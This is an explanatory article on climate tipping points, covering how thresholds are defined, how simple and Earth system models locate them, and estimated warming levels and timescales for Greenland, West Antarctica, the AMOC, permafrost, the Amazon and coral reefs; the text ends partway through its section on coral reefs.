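# Forecasting the timing of climate tipping points, and what the science says about human prospects to mid-century

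## What is a climate tipping point, and what would a date for one mean?

A climate tipping point is a level of warming, or of some other pressure, beyond which change in a part of the Earth system sustains itself. Researchers call such a part a tipping system. The candidates they discuss most often include the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica, the Amazon rainforest, warm-water coral reefs, permafrost (ground that stays frozen all year) and the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, or AMOC, which carries warm surface water north and returns cold water at depth. Researchers still disagree about whether some of these candidates have a threshold at all.

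Many effects of climate change, such as heatwaves and downpours, intensify roughly in step with warming and would stop intensifying soon after warming stopped. But a tipping system that had passed its threshold would keep changing even then.

### How a system tips

Greenland's ice sheet shows the mechanism. Its summit is more than 3,000 metres above sea level, where the air is cold partly because temperature falls by roughly 6 °C per kilometre of height. When summer melting exceeds snowfall, the surface sinks into warmer air, gaining about 0.6 °C for every 100 metres, so it melts faster the next summer and sinks further. In a cold enough climate, snowfall replaces the lost ice and this feedback stays weak. Beyond a certain amount of warming, snowfall cannot keep up, and the ice sheet keeps shrinking even if the climate stops warming. Cooling back to the old temperature may not restore the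 ice sheet, because the bare ground is at a lower altitude, where the air is warm enough to melt snow. Scientists call this failure to return along the same path hysteresis.

A one-line model behaves the same way. Let x be the state of the system and f the pressure on it, and let x change at the rate dx/dt = f + x − x³. With f at zero there are two stable states, x = −1 (say, ice) and x = +1 (no ice). As f slowly rises, the ice state drifts from −1 to about −0.58. At f = 2/(3√3), about 0.385, the ice state disappears and x moves to the other state, near 1.15. Lowering f back to 0.38 does not return x to the ice state, because x stays on the ice-free side until f drops below −0.385.

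That is tipping by slow forcing past a threshold, which is how most people picture it. Random variability, such as a run of bad years, can also tip a system before it reaches its threshold. At f = 0, a chance disturbance has to push x a full unit to tip the system, but at f = 0.3 a push of about 0.45 is enough. Nobody can calculate an exact date for this kind of tipping, only a probability per year.

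A system can also tip because the pressure on it rises too fast. In models of peat soils, the heat from decaying carbon escapes if warming is gradual, but if the same amount of warming happens quickly, microbes heat the soil faster than it can cool, causing runaway heating. The critical quantity is then the rate of warming, which a threshold in degrees leaves out.

### The official definition and its revision

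Definitions usually come from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body founded in 1988. The IPCC assesses published research but does none of its own. Its volunteer scientists are divided into three working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and adaptation, and cutting emissions. Outside experts and governments comment on the drafts, and government delegates then approve each summary for policymakers line by line. The process is slow, and its conclusions tend to be cautious. The latest full assessment, the Sixth Assessment Report (AR6), came out between 2021 and 2023, and the seventh is in progress.

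The IPCC uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. Likelihood terms stand for probabilities, while confidence terms describe the quality of the evidence for a finding and how far experts agree on it.

| IPCC term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% probability |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
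| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| High or very high confidence | Good evidence, and experts largely agree |
| Medium confidence | Evidence or agreement is partial |
| Low or very low confidence | Evidence is thin, or experts disagree |

The two scales are easy to mix up. "Low confidence" that an ice sheet will collapse means that the evidence is too weak to say much either way, not that collapse is improbable. Similarly, "medium confidence" does not mean a 50% chance.

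In AR6 the IPCC defined a tipping point as "a critical threshold beyond which a system reorganizes, often abruptly and/or irreversibly". In November 2025 the IPCC and the World Climate Research Programme brought specialists to Paris to reconsider this and related terms. According to the proceedings, *Earth system high-impact events, tipping points and their consequences* (2026), participants found the AR6 wording vague and noted that natural and social scientists were using it in conflicting ways. They thought "irreversibly" needed a timescale. They also disliked the emphasis on a single point, since some systems have several thresholds and it is the whole system that tips.

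Their replacement therefore defines the system first. A tipping system (or "element"; they did not choose between the terms) is a component of the Earth system that undergoes self-reinforcing change once it crosses a critical threshold, where the change is abrupt, irreversible on human timescales, or both. The tipping point is that threshold. Unlike AR6's definition, the new one requires self-reinforcement. The participants asked for a definition of "human timescales" but did not supply one, and whether a given system qualifies can depend on that definition.

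AR6 had defined "abrupt" by comparing the speed of a change with the system's own history. The participants preferred to call a change abrupt when the response accelerates out of proportion to whatever is driving it. They noted that an abrupt change can take anything from days to centuries, depending on the system, and that calling a change abrupt does not mean it is about to happen.

None of this is IPCC policy yet. The proceedings carry a disclaimer that they reflect only the participants' views and that the IPCC has not reviewed them. But some participants are also writing the seventh assessment, which will have the IPCC's first chapter devoted to the subject, so some version of the new wording may well appear there.

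### The dispute over the term

Other researchers doubt that better definitions will make the phrase useful. In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) object that it oversimplifies very different dynamics in natural and human systems, and that it conveys urgency without giving people a useful basis for action. Drawing on several social-science frameworks, they argue that tipping thresholds are too uncertain, and too abstract to most people, to work well as triggers for action or goals for governments. They also think the framing leads people to confuse policy benchmarks with properties of the climate. For example, the 1.5 °C limit is a benchmark that governments negotiated in Paris in 2015, not a temperature at which the planet as a whole tips.

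Rutgers' announcement of the paper, *The concept may be confusing the public and inhibiting action, researchers say*, cites an earlier version of this complaint. In a 2006 essay, editorial writers at *Nature* criticised the phrase "tipping point" for putting too much weight on deeply uncertain science and warned that this could breed fatalism. The Paris participants partly agreed, saying that inconsistent terminology and emotive storytelling had confused the public and, in some cases, put people off.

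Researchers led from the University of Exeter argue for keeping the concept in Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks*, because ordinary risk language does not capture tipping risks well. They argue that these risks are often irreversible and can set off failures in other systems. The risks also don't fit the usual grid of probability against impact, because experts cannot agree on a model or on the probabilities. The concept also matters in practice. If thresholds exist, the number of years the world spends above them matters as well as the peak temperature, which is easy to miss if damage is assumed to rise smoothly.

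I̶t̶ seems right to separate the two quarrels.

Gilmore has called for surveys and experiments on how people understand the phrase "tipping point". Their results will not change how ice sheets behave, but the criticism that the phrase is vague does apply to forecasts. A claim that "the climate will tip" cannot turn out right or wrong if it specifies no system, threshold or timescale.

### Three dates for one event

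Even a claim about a named system can leave unclear which of three times it means. The crossing date is the year the system passes its threshold and the change becomes self-sustaining. The transition time is how long the system then takes to reach its new state. The date of harm is when people suffer serious damage as a result, which depends on where they live and how well they have prepared as much as on changes in the ice or the ocean.

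Suppose, as a plausible illustration, that Greenland's ice sheet crosses its threshold in 2040 and then takes 3,000 years to melt. It holds enough water to raise global sea level by about 7.4 metres. At a constant rate, the sea would rise about 2.5 millimetres a year, reaching 15 centimetres by 2100 and a full metre in the 2440s. Self-reinforcing loss starts slowly, so the early rise would probably be smaller. A forecast that "Greenland tips by 2050" would be correct about the crossing date. It would be wrong by about 3,000 years if the forecaster meant that the ice would be gone by then, and by roughly 400 years, counting only Greenland's water, if the forecaster meant that the sea would have risen by the one metre at which a particular port's defences fail.

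Popular accounts often fail to distinguish these dates. One sentence in Grist goes from Greenland's meltwater to a disrupted Atlantic circulation to stretches of the US East Coast under water, without giving a year for any of them. Scientists take each of these possibilities seriously, but a reader could easily conclude that they would all happen at the same time.

The gaps can also be short. Coral can bleach and die within a few hot seasons, so a reef may cross its tipping point, change, and leave the people who fish there worse off, all within a decade or two. Harm can also come before a tipping point is crossed, since seas are already rising and reefs are already bleaching, whether or not anything has tipped.

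Global Tipping Points distinguishes fast systems, which even a short overshoot (a period above the threshold before temperatures fall back) can tip, from slow ones, which can tolerate a temporary overshoot. For an ice sheet, global temperature may therefore pass the critical level well before the year in which ice loss becomes self-sustaining. If the world cools soon enough, the loss never becomes self-sustaining.

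### How warm it is, and how warm it will be

To turn a threshold in degrees into a year, a forecaster needs to know current warming and its likely path. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather and climate agency, put the average global temperature for January to September 2026 at about 1.47 °C above the 1850–1900 level in its *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026). Those data stop before the peak of a very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that raises global temperatures. On 6 November the European Union's Copernicus service gave 2026 as a whole a more than 99% chance of exceeding 1.5 °C, according to an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *1.5摄氏度升温阈值99%被突破，厄尔尼诺还将推高全球气温* (潘, 2026).

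Single years are a poor guide, however. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) reported WMO figures of 1.55 °C for 2024 and 1.43 °C for 2025, each ±0.13 °C, in *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'…기후변화 대응 의지 있나*, but the planet's underlying warming did not reverse between those years. Scientists therefore state the global warming level as an average over many years. In September 2026, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) put warming so far at around 1.4 °C, Argus Media reported. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) gives a warming level of 1.3 °C for 2024, compared with 1.55 °C for that single year. So a system with a threshold at 1.5 °C did not necessarily cross it in 2024. Averaging also delays the result, because a 20-year mean centred on a given year is complete only a decade later, unless forecasts fill in the missing years.

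The newest estimates of warming by 2100 are close. According to the UN News account in Global Issues' *Global warming will breach 1.5°C* (2026), UNEP expects warming to reach 2.8 °C this century under current policies and to keep rising afterwards, and full delivery of national pledges would lower that figure only to 2.6 °C. Climate Action Tracker, an independent group that rates governments' climate policies, estimates 2.7 °C under current policies, with a range of 2.2 to 3.4 °C. UNEP had published a figure of 2.6 °C a month before its 2.8 °C figure. These estimates differ by much less than the width of Climate Action Tracker's range.

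The headline figures leave out 2050, but a reasonable estimate for that year is about 2 °C of warming. The intermediate emissions scenario in the IPCC's AR6, SSP2-4.5, assumes a path of future emissions that leads to about 2.7 °C late in the century, close to the warming expected under current policies. For 2041–2060, the IPCC's best estimate under this scenario is 2.0 °C, with a very likely range of 1.6 to 2.5 °C. A rule of thumb from UNEP gives nearly the same result. Every five years of emissions at the current level raise peak warming by about 0.1 °C, according to the UNEP summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Starting from 1.4 °C, that makes about 1.9 °C by 2050.

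Very rapid emissions cuts would keep mid-century warming only about 0.2 or 0.3 °C below the working figure for current policies. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that UNEP now regards passing 1.5 °C as unavoidable, and that its lowest remaining pathway peaks at 1.7–1.8 °C around mid-century. By 2100 the gap between the low pathway and current policies grows to more than a degree, because temperatures on the low pathway have about an even chance of being back at 1.5 °C. The date of a crossing before 2050 therefore depends less on the emissions path than on where the threshold lies.

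## How do climate models reveal where a threshold lies?

Researchers warm the climate gradually in models to see which parts of it tip, because they can't run that experiment on the real planet. The models range from single equations solvable by hand to Earth system models, which simulate the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice together and need a supercomputer. The single equations show clearly how a threshold arises. Locating a real threshold requires Earth system models, and those results are much less reliable.

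### Stommel's two boxes

The best-known simple model concerns the Atlantic circulation. *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow* (Stommel, 1961) describes two stirred vessels of water, one warm and salty, the other cold and fresher, joined by a thin tube at the bottom and an overflow at the top. Denser water flows through the tube to the lighter side, and the same amount returns through the overflow. Low temperature makes the cold vessel's water denser, but low salinity makes that water lighter. When temperature has the larger effect, water leaves the cold vessel through the tube, much as cold deep water leaves the northern Atlantic.

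A common simplification holds the temperature difference fixed and scales the model so that temperature alone would drive a flow of strength 1. Let y be the salinity difference between the boxes and F the rate at which fresh water enters the cold one. The flow is then 1 − y, and

dy/dt = F − |1 − y|y.

Fresh water increases the difference in salinity between the boxes, and the flow reduces it by mixing their water. A weaker flow brings less salt to the cold box, so the water there becomes fresher and lighter, which weakens the flow further. Oceanographers call this the salt-advection feedback.

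The flow is steady when mixing removes fresh water as fast as it arrives. For a positive flow q and freshwater input F, this means q(1 − q) = F. The left side has a maximum of 0.25, at q = 0.5. As F rises from 0 to 0.25, the strong circulation loses only half its strength. Above 0.25, no positive flow can remove fresh water fast enough, so the strong circulation no longer has a steady state.

At F = 0.2, the equation q² − q + 0.2 = 0 gives flows of about 0.72 and 0.28. There is also a reversed flow of −0.17, driven by salt instead of temperature. The flow of 0.28 is unstable. A slightly stronger flow recovers to 0.72, while a slightly weaker one keeps weakening until it reverses.

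| Fresh water F | Strong flow (stable) | Middle flow (unstable) | Reversed flow (stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.09 |
| 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.50, about to vanish | 0.50 | −0.21 |
| 0.30 | none | none | −0.24 |

Suppose F rises from 0.2 to 0.3, stays there for a while, and then returns to 0.2. The flow ends up at −0.17 instead of returning to 0.72, and the strong circulation does not return until F has fallen to zero. Stommel noticed this hysteresis and wrote that such a system was "inherently frought with possibilities for speculation about climatic change". *Stommel's 1961 Tellus Paper on Thermohaline Circulation Stability* (Marotzke, 2026) describes his paper as having no scientific precedent and being very slow to attract interest.

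### Adding fresh water and taking it away

Researchers look for the same behaviour in a full climate model by adding fresh water to the simulated North Atlantic, a procedure called hosing. They slowly increase the amount until the circulation collapses, then decrease it just as slowly until the circulation returns. If the collapse and the recovery happen at different amounts, the model has hysteresis.

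The forcing has to rise slowly because the circulation takes time to respond, and a fast rise makes the threshold look higher than it is. In Stommel's equation, one unit of time is roughly how long a full-strength flow takes to flush the box. The true threshold is F = 0.25. If F rises by 0.001 per unit of time, the flow stops when F is about 0.27. If F rises ten times faster, the flow stops at about 0.34.

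van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, ran the slow version in the Community Earth System Model, keeping greenhouse gases at pre-industrial levels. Ocean flows come in sverdrups (Sv), where 1 Sv is a million cubic metres per second. Each year they increased the flow of fresh water into the Atlantic between 20°N and 50°N by 0.0003 Sv, and took the same amount out of the rest of the ocean surface. After 2,200 model years the input had reached 0.66 Sv, roughly three times the flow of the Amazon river.

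The AMOC weakened gradually for centuries, then tipped around model year 1758, when the freshwater input was about 0.53 Sv. Its flow fell from about 10 Sv to 2 Sv within a century. The input rose by only 0.03 Sv over that time, so the extra water can hardly have caused the collapse directly. To check this, van Westen and colleagues divided the loss of flow (8 Sv) by the extra fresh water that accumulated during the collapse (1.5 Sv-years), which gives about 5.3 per year. A ratio far above 1 means that feedbacks caused most of the weakening, while one far below 1 means that the added water caused it directly. The ratio is 0.36 for an older experiment that added a full sverdrup for 50 years.

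The return leg doubled the length of the simulation to 4,400 model years. *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2023) found a gap of about 0.4 Sv between the collapse point and the recovery point. Once recovery began, it was about six times faster than the collapse, mainly because of the distribution of sea ice. The whole loop took six months on 1,024 processor cores (Rahmstorf, 2024, *New study suggests the Atlantic overturning circulation AMOC "is on tipping course"*), so few groups are likely to repeat it with other models.

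In a method that takes less computing time, modellers add a large amount of fresh water for a limited period, then stop and check whether the AMOC recovers. *TIPMIP-OCEAN experimental protocol phase 1* (Swingedouw, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier comparison in which the AMOC failed to recover in half the models. Every model had received the same fresh water input, so the different results came from differences between the models.

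### Holding the warming at a fixed level

Fresh water is only one of the pressures that warming puts on the ocean, and it can't be used to find thresholds for forests or permafrost. Modelers can test for a threshold more directly by warming a model to a chosen level, stopping there, and checking whether the ocean, forests or permafrost keep changing.

The wait has to be long because change is slow near a threshold. In Stommel's equation, a jump in F from 0.2 to 0.35 stops the flow in about 5 units of time. After a jump to 0.26, just past the threshold, the flow takes about 25 units to stop. A simulation that ends in 2100 can therefore cross a tipping point without anyone noticing. The deep ocean and the ice sheets also go on adjusting for centuries after any warming, so continued change doesn't prove that a system has tipped. To check, modellers also cool the model again and see whether the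 system returns to its earlier state.

Until recently each group did this in its own way, which made it hard to tell whether thresholds differed because of the models or because of the experiments. The Tipping Points Modelling Intercomparison Project, or TIPMIP, gives everyone the same instructions. Jones, Bossert and colleagues (2026), in *The TIPMIP Earth system model experiment protocol*, set out these steps:

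1. Start from a stable pre-industrial climate and emit carbon dioxide at a constant rate that warms the model by 2 °C per century, about the pace of the last 50 years.
2. When warming reaches 2 °C, start a separate run with zero emissions and continue it for at least 300 years. Do the same at 4 °C.
3. Fifty years into each zero-emission run, start another run that removes carbon dioxide as fast as the first step added it, until the model is back below its pre-industrial temperature.
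4. When the run cooling from 4 °C passes 2 °C, start one more zero-emission run.

The last step produces a second simulated climate at about 2 °C, reached by cooling instead of warming. If its forests or ocean currents differ from those in the first, that is a sign of hysteresis, meaning that the climate's state depends on how it reached that temperature.

The emission rate has to differ between models because some warm much more than others for the same emissions. The UK model UKESM1.2 warms at the agreed pace with emissions of 8 billion tonnes of carbon a year, and the American model GFDL-ESM2M does so with 18.5 billion.

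Twelve models had run the protocol by July 2026. Jones and colleagues report that, on average, warming stops if emissions stop at 2 °C but continues slowly for centuries if they stop at 4 °C. This complicates the experiment, because a forest that keeps dying in the 4 °C run may be responding to new warming rather than to its own feedbacks.

Results on tipping itself are still sparse. In a report on its March 2026 workshop in Kyoto, the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP, 2026) describes TIPMIP runs in which UKESM has an AMOC threshold. Below a certain level of warming, the circulation stabilises or recovers after emissions stop, and above it the decline continues. A European model, EC-Earth3-ESM, gave a more reassuring result. Guo, Koenigk and colleagues (2026) warmed it by up to 10 °C, held it at levels between 1.5 and 9 °C, and then cooled it. According to CMIP, the AMOC recovered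 and temporarily became stronger than at the start, with little or no hysteresis. The two results are compatible in principle, because a circulation that keeps weakening in a warm world might still recover in a cooling one. But a government would judge the importance of an overshoot very differently depending on which result it relied on.

Comparisons across all the models will be more informative than either result. DKRZ's *First steps towards the realisation of the Tipping Point Modelling Intercomparison Project* (2026), a progress report from the German climate computing centre, said the first papers making these comparisons should be ready for submission by June 2026.

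TIPMIP's ocean experiments combine the warming runs with hosing. In one set, modellers raise the fresh water added around Greenland to 0.3 Sv while the model warms towards 2 °C, hold both, and then reverse both. Swingedouw and colleagues call this idealised, and about 350 years of it would require roughly all the water in the Greenland ice sheet. A more realistic set adds fresh water based on estimates of Greenland's actual and projected melt from 1920 to 2100. By spring 2026, modellers had signed up eight models for the idealised set and only three for the realistic one.

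### Warming an ice sheet in steps

Three hundred years is too short for an ice sheet to adjust fully to a temperature change, so researchers run an ice-sheet model on its own, without a full ocean and atmosphere, which makes very long simulations practical. They raise the temperature by a small step and hold it there until the ice volume settles, which can take tens of thousands of model years. Then they record the volume and raise the temperature again. After the warmest step, they lower the temperature in the same way. Plotted against temperature, the volumes form one curve for warming and another for cooling, and a gap between the curves indicates hysteresis. A sudden drop in the warming curve marks a tipping point.

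The size of the steps limits how precisely an experiment can locate the threshold. The one-line model introduced earlier tips when the pressure f reaches about 0.385. If an experimenter raises f in steps of 0.1, the model does not tip at 0.3 but does at 0.4, so the experimenter can conclude only that the threshold lies between those two values.

Garbe and colleagues did this kind of experiment for Antarctica in 2020. Jones and colleagues cite it for the finding that an ice sheet may need much colder temperatures to regrow than those at which it collapsed. TIPMIP also plans to standardise this method, by feeding the polar climates from its Earth system models into separate ice-sheet models. DKRZ reported in spring 2026 that the group had defined these experiments but had not yet submitted the paper describing them.

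### Searching the simulations that already exist

All these methods start with a system that researchers already suspect has a threshold. Researchers can also search existing simulations of future climate for any abrupt change. In 2015 Drijfhout and colleagues did this by eye for CMIP5, the generation of models before the current CMIP6, and catalogued 37 abrupt shifts. Later teams automated the search. In 2020 Bathiany and colleagues adapted an algorithm that finds edges in photographs to detect sharp changes in space and time. In 2025 Terpstra and colleagues applied the same idea to CMIP6 runs in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, and Angevaare and Drijfhout developed a different method for the ocean and sea ice.

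Alinaghi, Drijfhout and colleagues (2026), in *State transitions in land-vegetation systems emerge at Paris Agreement warming levels*, extended the 2025 ocean search to the land. They covered about 1,800 simulations from 54 CMIP6 models, under emissions scenarios from very low to very high. Their program first picks out connected regions of at least a million square kilometres where something unusual may be happening. It then averages each region and looks for either of two patterns:

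- In an abrupt change, the region jumps within a decade or two by much more than its natural variability, usually from one distinct level to another.
- In a state transition, which may be gradual, the total change is large compared with both natural variability and the average change at the same latitudes.

The researchers then removed by hand the cases caused only by land use, such as forest that a scenario converts to cropland. To find the warming level at which a shift begins, they fitted straight-line segments to each record, took the year in which the slope changes, and read off the model's global warming around that year.

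Researchers found 47 cases in nine categories, counting each kind of shift in each model as one case. The categories include Amazon dieback, thawing permafrost and the northward spread of boreal forest. Most of the cases begin at 2 °C of global warming or less.

That result is alarming, but it has two limits. The search does not test whether a change would reverse if the world cooled, so it finds possible tipping points, not proven ones. Also, the warming levels for each category are averages over only the models in which the shift occurs. They therefore indicate when a shift would start if it happens at all, not how likely it is.

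For the Amazon, Alinaghi and colleagues found dieback in models where vegetation can change its distribution, and greening only in models where modellers fix that distribution in advance. Differences in rainfall explain much of the contrast. But if a model cannot replace forest with grassland, a search of its output will not find that shift at any level of warming.

### Why a model's threshold may be the wrong one

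van Westen and colleagues needed about 80 times Greenland's present melt to tip the AMOC, which sounds like a comfortable margin. They do not think it is one. In their model, as in many others, the AMOC starts out carrying salt out of the Atlantic at its southern edge, whereas observations suggest that the real AMOC carries salt in. The sign matters because a weakening AMOC that exports salt leaves more of it behind, which makes the water denser and props the circulation up. If the AMOC imports salt, weakening makes the Atlantic fresher and the circulation weaker still. The error comes mainly from the simulated balance of rain and evaporation over the Indian Ocean. The experiment also left out global warming, which weakens the AMOC by itself. Both omissions make the model too stable, and van Westen and colleagues conclude that the real AMOC may be much closer to tipping than the simulated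 one. Other work on salinity errors points the same way. Correcting them gives a stronger projected decline this century, according to ICCI's *AMOC May Weaken by Around 50% This Century with Even "Moderate" Emissions* (2026), from the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative.

Not everyone accepts that salt transport at the southern edge determines where the threshold lies. Swingedouw and colleagues cite studies in which this feedback matters only on timescales longer than a century, and others in which sea ice or salt entering the far North Atlantic matters more. So although the bias is well established, its effect on the threshold is less certain.

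Missing meltwater is another reason to suspect that models are too stable, although adding Greenland's melt has little effect at first. *Datasets and protocols for including anomalous freshwater from melting ice sheets* (Schmidt, Mankoff and colleagues, 2025) notes that simulations of the past century have generally left out the growing loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, and supplies the data to include it. *Weak 21st-century AMOC response to Greenland meltwater* (2026) finds that Greenland's melt weakens the AMOC by about 1 Sv or less by 2100 in standard models. *Greenland Meltwater Increases Future AMOC Weakening* (Klein, Imdieke and Pearson, 2026) summarises a study in which the effect grows after 2100 but does not cause an abrupt collapse. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with EC-Earth3. Guo's run also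 included a melting Greenland ice sheet, so missing meltwater cannot explain why the AMOC recovered there. Leaving out meltwater would matter most in a model already close to its threshold, where a little extra freshwater could be enough to cross it.

On land, too, most of the gaps probably make models too stable. CMIP6 models can simulate gradual permafrost thaw, Jones and colleagues write, but their grids are too coarse to capture how unevenly real ground thaws. Where ice-rich soil collapses or a lake forms, the ground can thaw as deeply within years as it would in many decades of gradual warming from the surface. Many models also lack realistic fire. Burning opens up a forest, which lets it dry out and grass move in, and both make the next fire more likely. A model without that feedback may keep its forest at a level of warming where a real forest would be lost.

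Modellers' habits may add to the problem. Jones and colleagues report a widespread feeling that model builders make their models too stable, deliberately or not. This is plausible, because a model whose ocean circulation collapsed in a test run of the pre-industrial climate would look broken, and its builders would adjust it until the collapse went away. TIPMIP may therefore produce few tipping events. Its organisers are considering a second round that would force a system to tip, by adding an outside push or changing the model's settings, and compare the result with an otherwise identical run.

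The effect of coarse ocean grids is less clear. Standard models have ocean cells about 1° (roughly 100 kilometres) across, too wide to resolve the eddies that carry meltwater away from the coast. CMIP lists missing eddies among the reasons why models may change too smoothly and reversibly, but the one direct test among these studies does not support that. *Weak 21st-century AMOC response to Greenland meltwater* used an ocean model fine enough to resolve strong eddies and still found a weak response to Greenland's melt this century.

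Some errors could make a model tip too easily. An ice-sheet model running on its own misses changes in winds and snowfall that might protect the ice. CMIP describes coupled simulations in which East Antarctica is more stable than researchers had thought, partly because they include these changes. A simulated Amazon that starts out too dry needs less warming to die back, and one with only a few plant types may die all at once, whereas a more varied forest would lose its most vulnerable trees first. The Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *How to Make Model Experiments on the Atlantic Overturning Circulation More Realistic* criticises many hosing studies for unrealistic assumptions about where the added fresh water ends up, which depends on its timing, place and source. Spreading it evenly over the open ocean could put too much of it where deep water forms. A very large amount of fresh water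 can also force the circulation to shut down, which is easy to mistake for tipping.

Fast forcing makes a threshold look higher than it is, as Stommel's equation showed. Very slow forcing avoids that error but cannot reveal tipping caused by the rate of change, which matters because the real climate is changing quickly. The collapse in van Westen's simulation came after more than 1,700 years of slowly increasing freshwater input, so it is good evidence that a complex model can tip but poor evidence of how much warming would tip the Atlantic circulation.

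On balance, the known errors seem to make models too stable, at least for the AMOC, permafrost and forests. Nobody has measured by how much, so subtracting a standard safety margin from every model's threshold would be guesswork. It would be better to test the models against a real event. About 8,200 years ago, lakes dammed by the remains of the North American ice sheet burst into the Atlantic and disrupted the AMOC. The resulting cooling lasted only about a century, which suggests the circulation did not pass its threshold. In TIPMIP's version of the event, modellers add a similar flood to the Labrador Sea and compare the outcome with the geological record. If the estimate of the flood is about right, a model whose AMOC never recovers is probably too sensitive, and one whose AMOC barely changes is probably too stable. By spring 2026, five models had been entered for this experiment.

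## At what warming might each system tip, and in which decade would that be?

Most of the threshold figures cited today come from one synthesis, *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*, by Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022). They reviewed the research published since an influential first list of tipping systems in 2008, and ran no new simulations. For each candidate system, they recorded the evidence that change would sustain itself, the warming at which that might begin, whether the change would reverse and how long it would take. They then used their own judgement to set a minimum, central and maximum threshold. Their final list contains sixteen systems.

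Estimating Greenland's threshold took a lot of judgement. One ice-sheet model put it at about 1.6 °C of global warming, with a range of 0.8 to 3.2 °C. Another gave 1.5 °C and a third 2.7 °C. A fourth, which coupled the ice to the atmosphere, showed no threshold for the collapse of the whole sheet, although some of the loss became irreversible at around 2 to 2.5 °C. The geological record suggests a low threshold, because the ice sheet probably collapsed during a long warm period about 400,000 years ago, when the world was more than 1.5 °C warmer than in pre-industrial times. Armstrong McKay and colleagues settled on 1.5 °C, with a range of 0.8 to 3.0 °C. There is no formula for combining this evidence, and another group could reasonably have chosen 2 °C.

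They call a tipping point "possible" once warming passes the minimum estimate and "likely" once it passes the central estimate. This use of "likely" is weaker than the IPCC's, which requires a probability of at least 66%. If the central estimate is the middle of what experts believe, passing it makes a crossing only slightly more probable than not.

Armstrong McKay, Buxton and colleagues (2025) revised some of the ranges in *Status of Earth system tipping points*, a chapter of the University of Exeter's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*. The table uses their revised ranges and the 2022 figures for everything else, including all the transition times.

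| System | Central threshold | Range | Transition time in years | Confidence that it can tip (2025) | Confidence in the threshold (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-water coral reefs | 1.2 °C | 1.0–1.5 °C | About 10 | High, for single reefs and regional clusters | High, but for an older figure of 1.5 °C |
| Greenland ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 0.8–3.4 °C | 10,000 (1,000–15,000) | High | High |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 1.5 °C | 1.0–3.0 °C | 2,000 (500–13,000) | High | High |
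| Permafrost, abrupt thaw | 1.5 °C | 1.0–2.3 °C | 200 (100–300) | Medium, regionally | Medium |
| Amazon rainforest | 3.5 °C | 1.5–6.0 °C | 100 (50–200) | High locally, medium regionally, low for the whole forest | Low |

The two confidence columns rate different things. The 2025 ratings cover only whether a system could tip under plausible future conditions, so a high rating does not mean that it will. The 2022 ratings cover the threshold itself, but even thresholds rated with high confidence have been revised. The reef estimate fell from 1.5 to 1.2 °C within about a year, and West Antarctica's range had been 3.5 to 5.5 °C in 2008.

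### What would drive each change

Greenland's main feedback is the one described earlier, in which a melting surface sinks into warmer air. West Antarctica is vulnerable because much of its ice rests on a bed that is below sea level and slopes down towards the interior. If warm seawater pushes back the grounding line, where the ice lifts off the bed and begins to float, the ice at that line becomes thicker. Thicker ice flows out faster, so the line keeps retreating until it reaches higher ground.

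Some researchers have proposed a second mechanism, in which floating ice shelves break up and leave cliffs so tall that they collapse under their own weight. Nobody has observed this in Antarctica, and a 2024 study with three ice-sheet models found West Antarctica less vulnerable to it than earlier work suggested.

Studies also disagree about whether part of West Antarctica has already tipped. Among those that Armstrong McKay and colleagues reviewed in 2025, one finds that glaciers flowing into the Amundsen Sea may have passed a tipping point, and another finds that they have not. The reviewers kept the range of 1 to 3 °C, but added that even 1 °C may be unsafe and suggested a precautionary limit of 0.5 °C, which the world passed decades ago.

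About a third of the rain in the Amazon basin comes from water that trees draw from the soil and release into the air. When trees die, less rain falls downwind, and more trees die there. The fire feedback described earlier does similar damage over smaller areas.

Clearing the Amazon forest also weakens its recycling of rainfall, so the warming at which it might tip depends on how much has been cleared. Modelling by Wunderling and colleagues puts regional dieback at 3.7–4.0 °C of warming with no deforestation, but at 1.5–1.9 °C if deforestation reaches 22–28%. In 2025, Armstrong McKay and colleagues lowered their minimum threshold for the Amazon from 2 to 1.5 °C because of results like these. Estimating when the Amazon might tip therefore requires a forecast of Brazilian land policy as well as of the climate.

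Permafrost tips in patches, at different temperatures. Where ice-rich ground slumps or a pond forms, the thaw can keep deepening even without further warming, but the total thaw across all patches rises roughly in proportion to warming. The 2025 assessment therefore treats permafrost as a regional tipping system but not a global one, so there is no single year in which all of it would tip. The 2022 list also included a sudden collapse at about 4 °C (3–6 °C), driven by heat from decaying soil, with low confidence in that threshold.

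### Are coral reefs already tipping?

Reef-building corals live with algae that feed them. If the water stays too hot for weeks, the corals expel the algae and turn white, which is called bleaching, and if the heat lasts they die. A reef can recover if it gets enough cool years, but if heatwaves return too soon, the coral skeleton crumbles and seaweed takes over. Corals then struggle to return even if the water cools.

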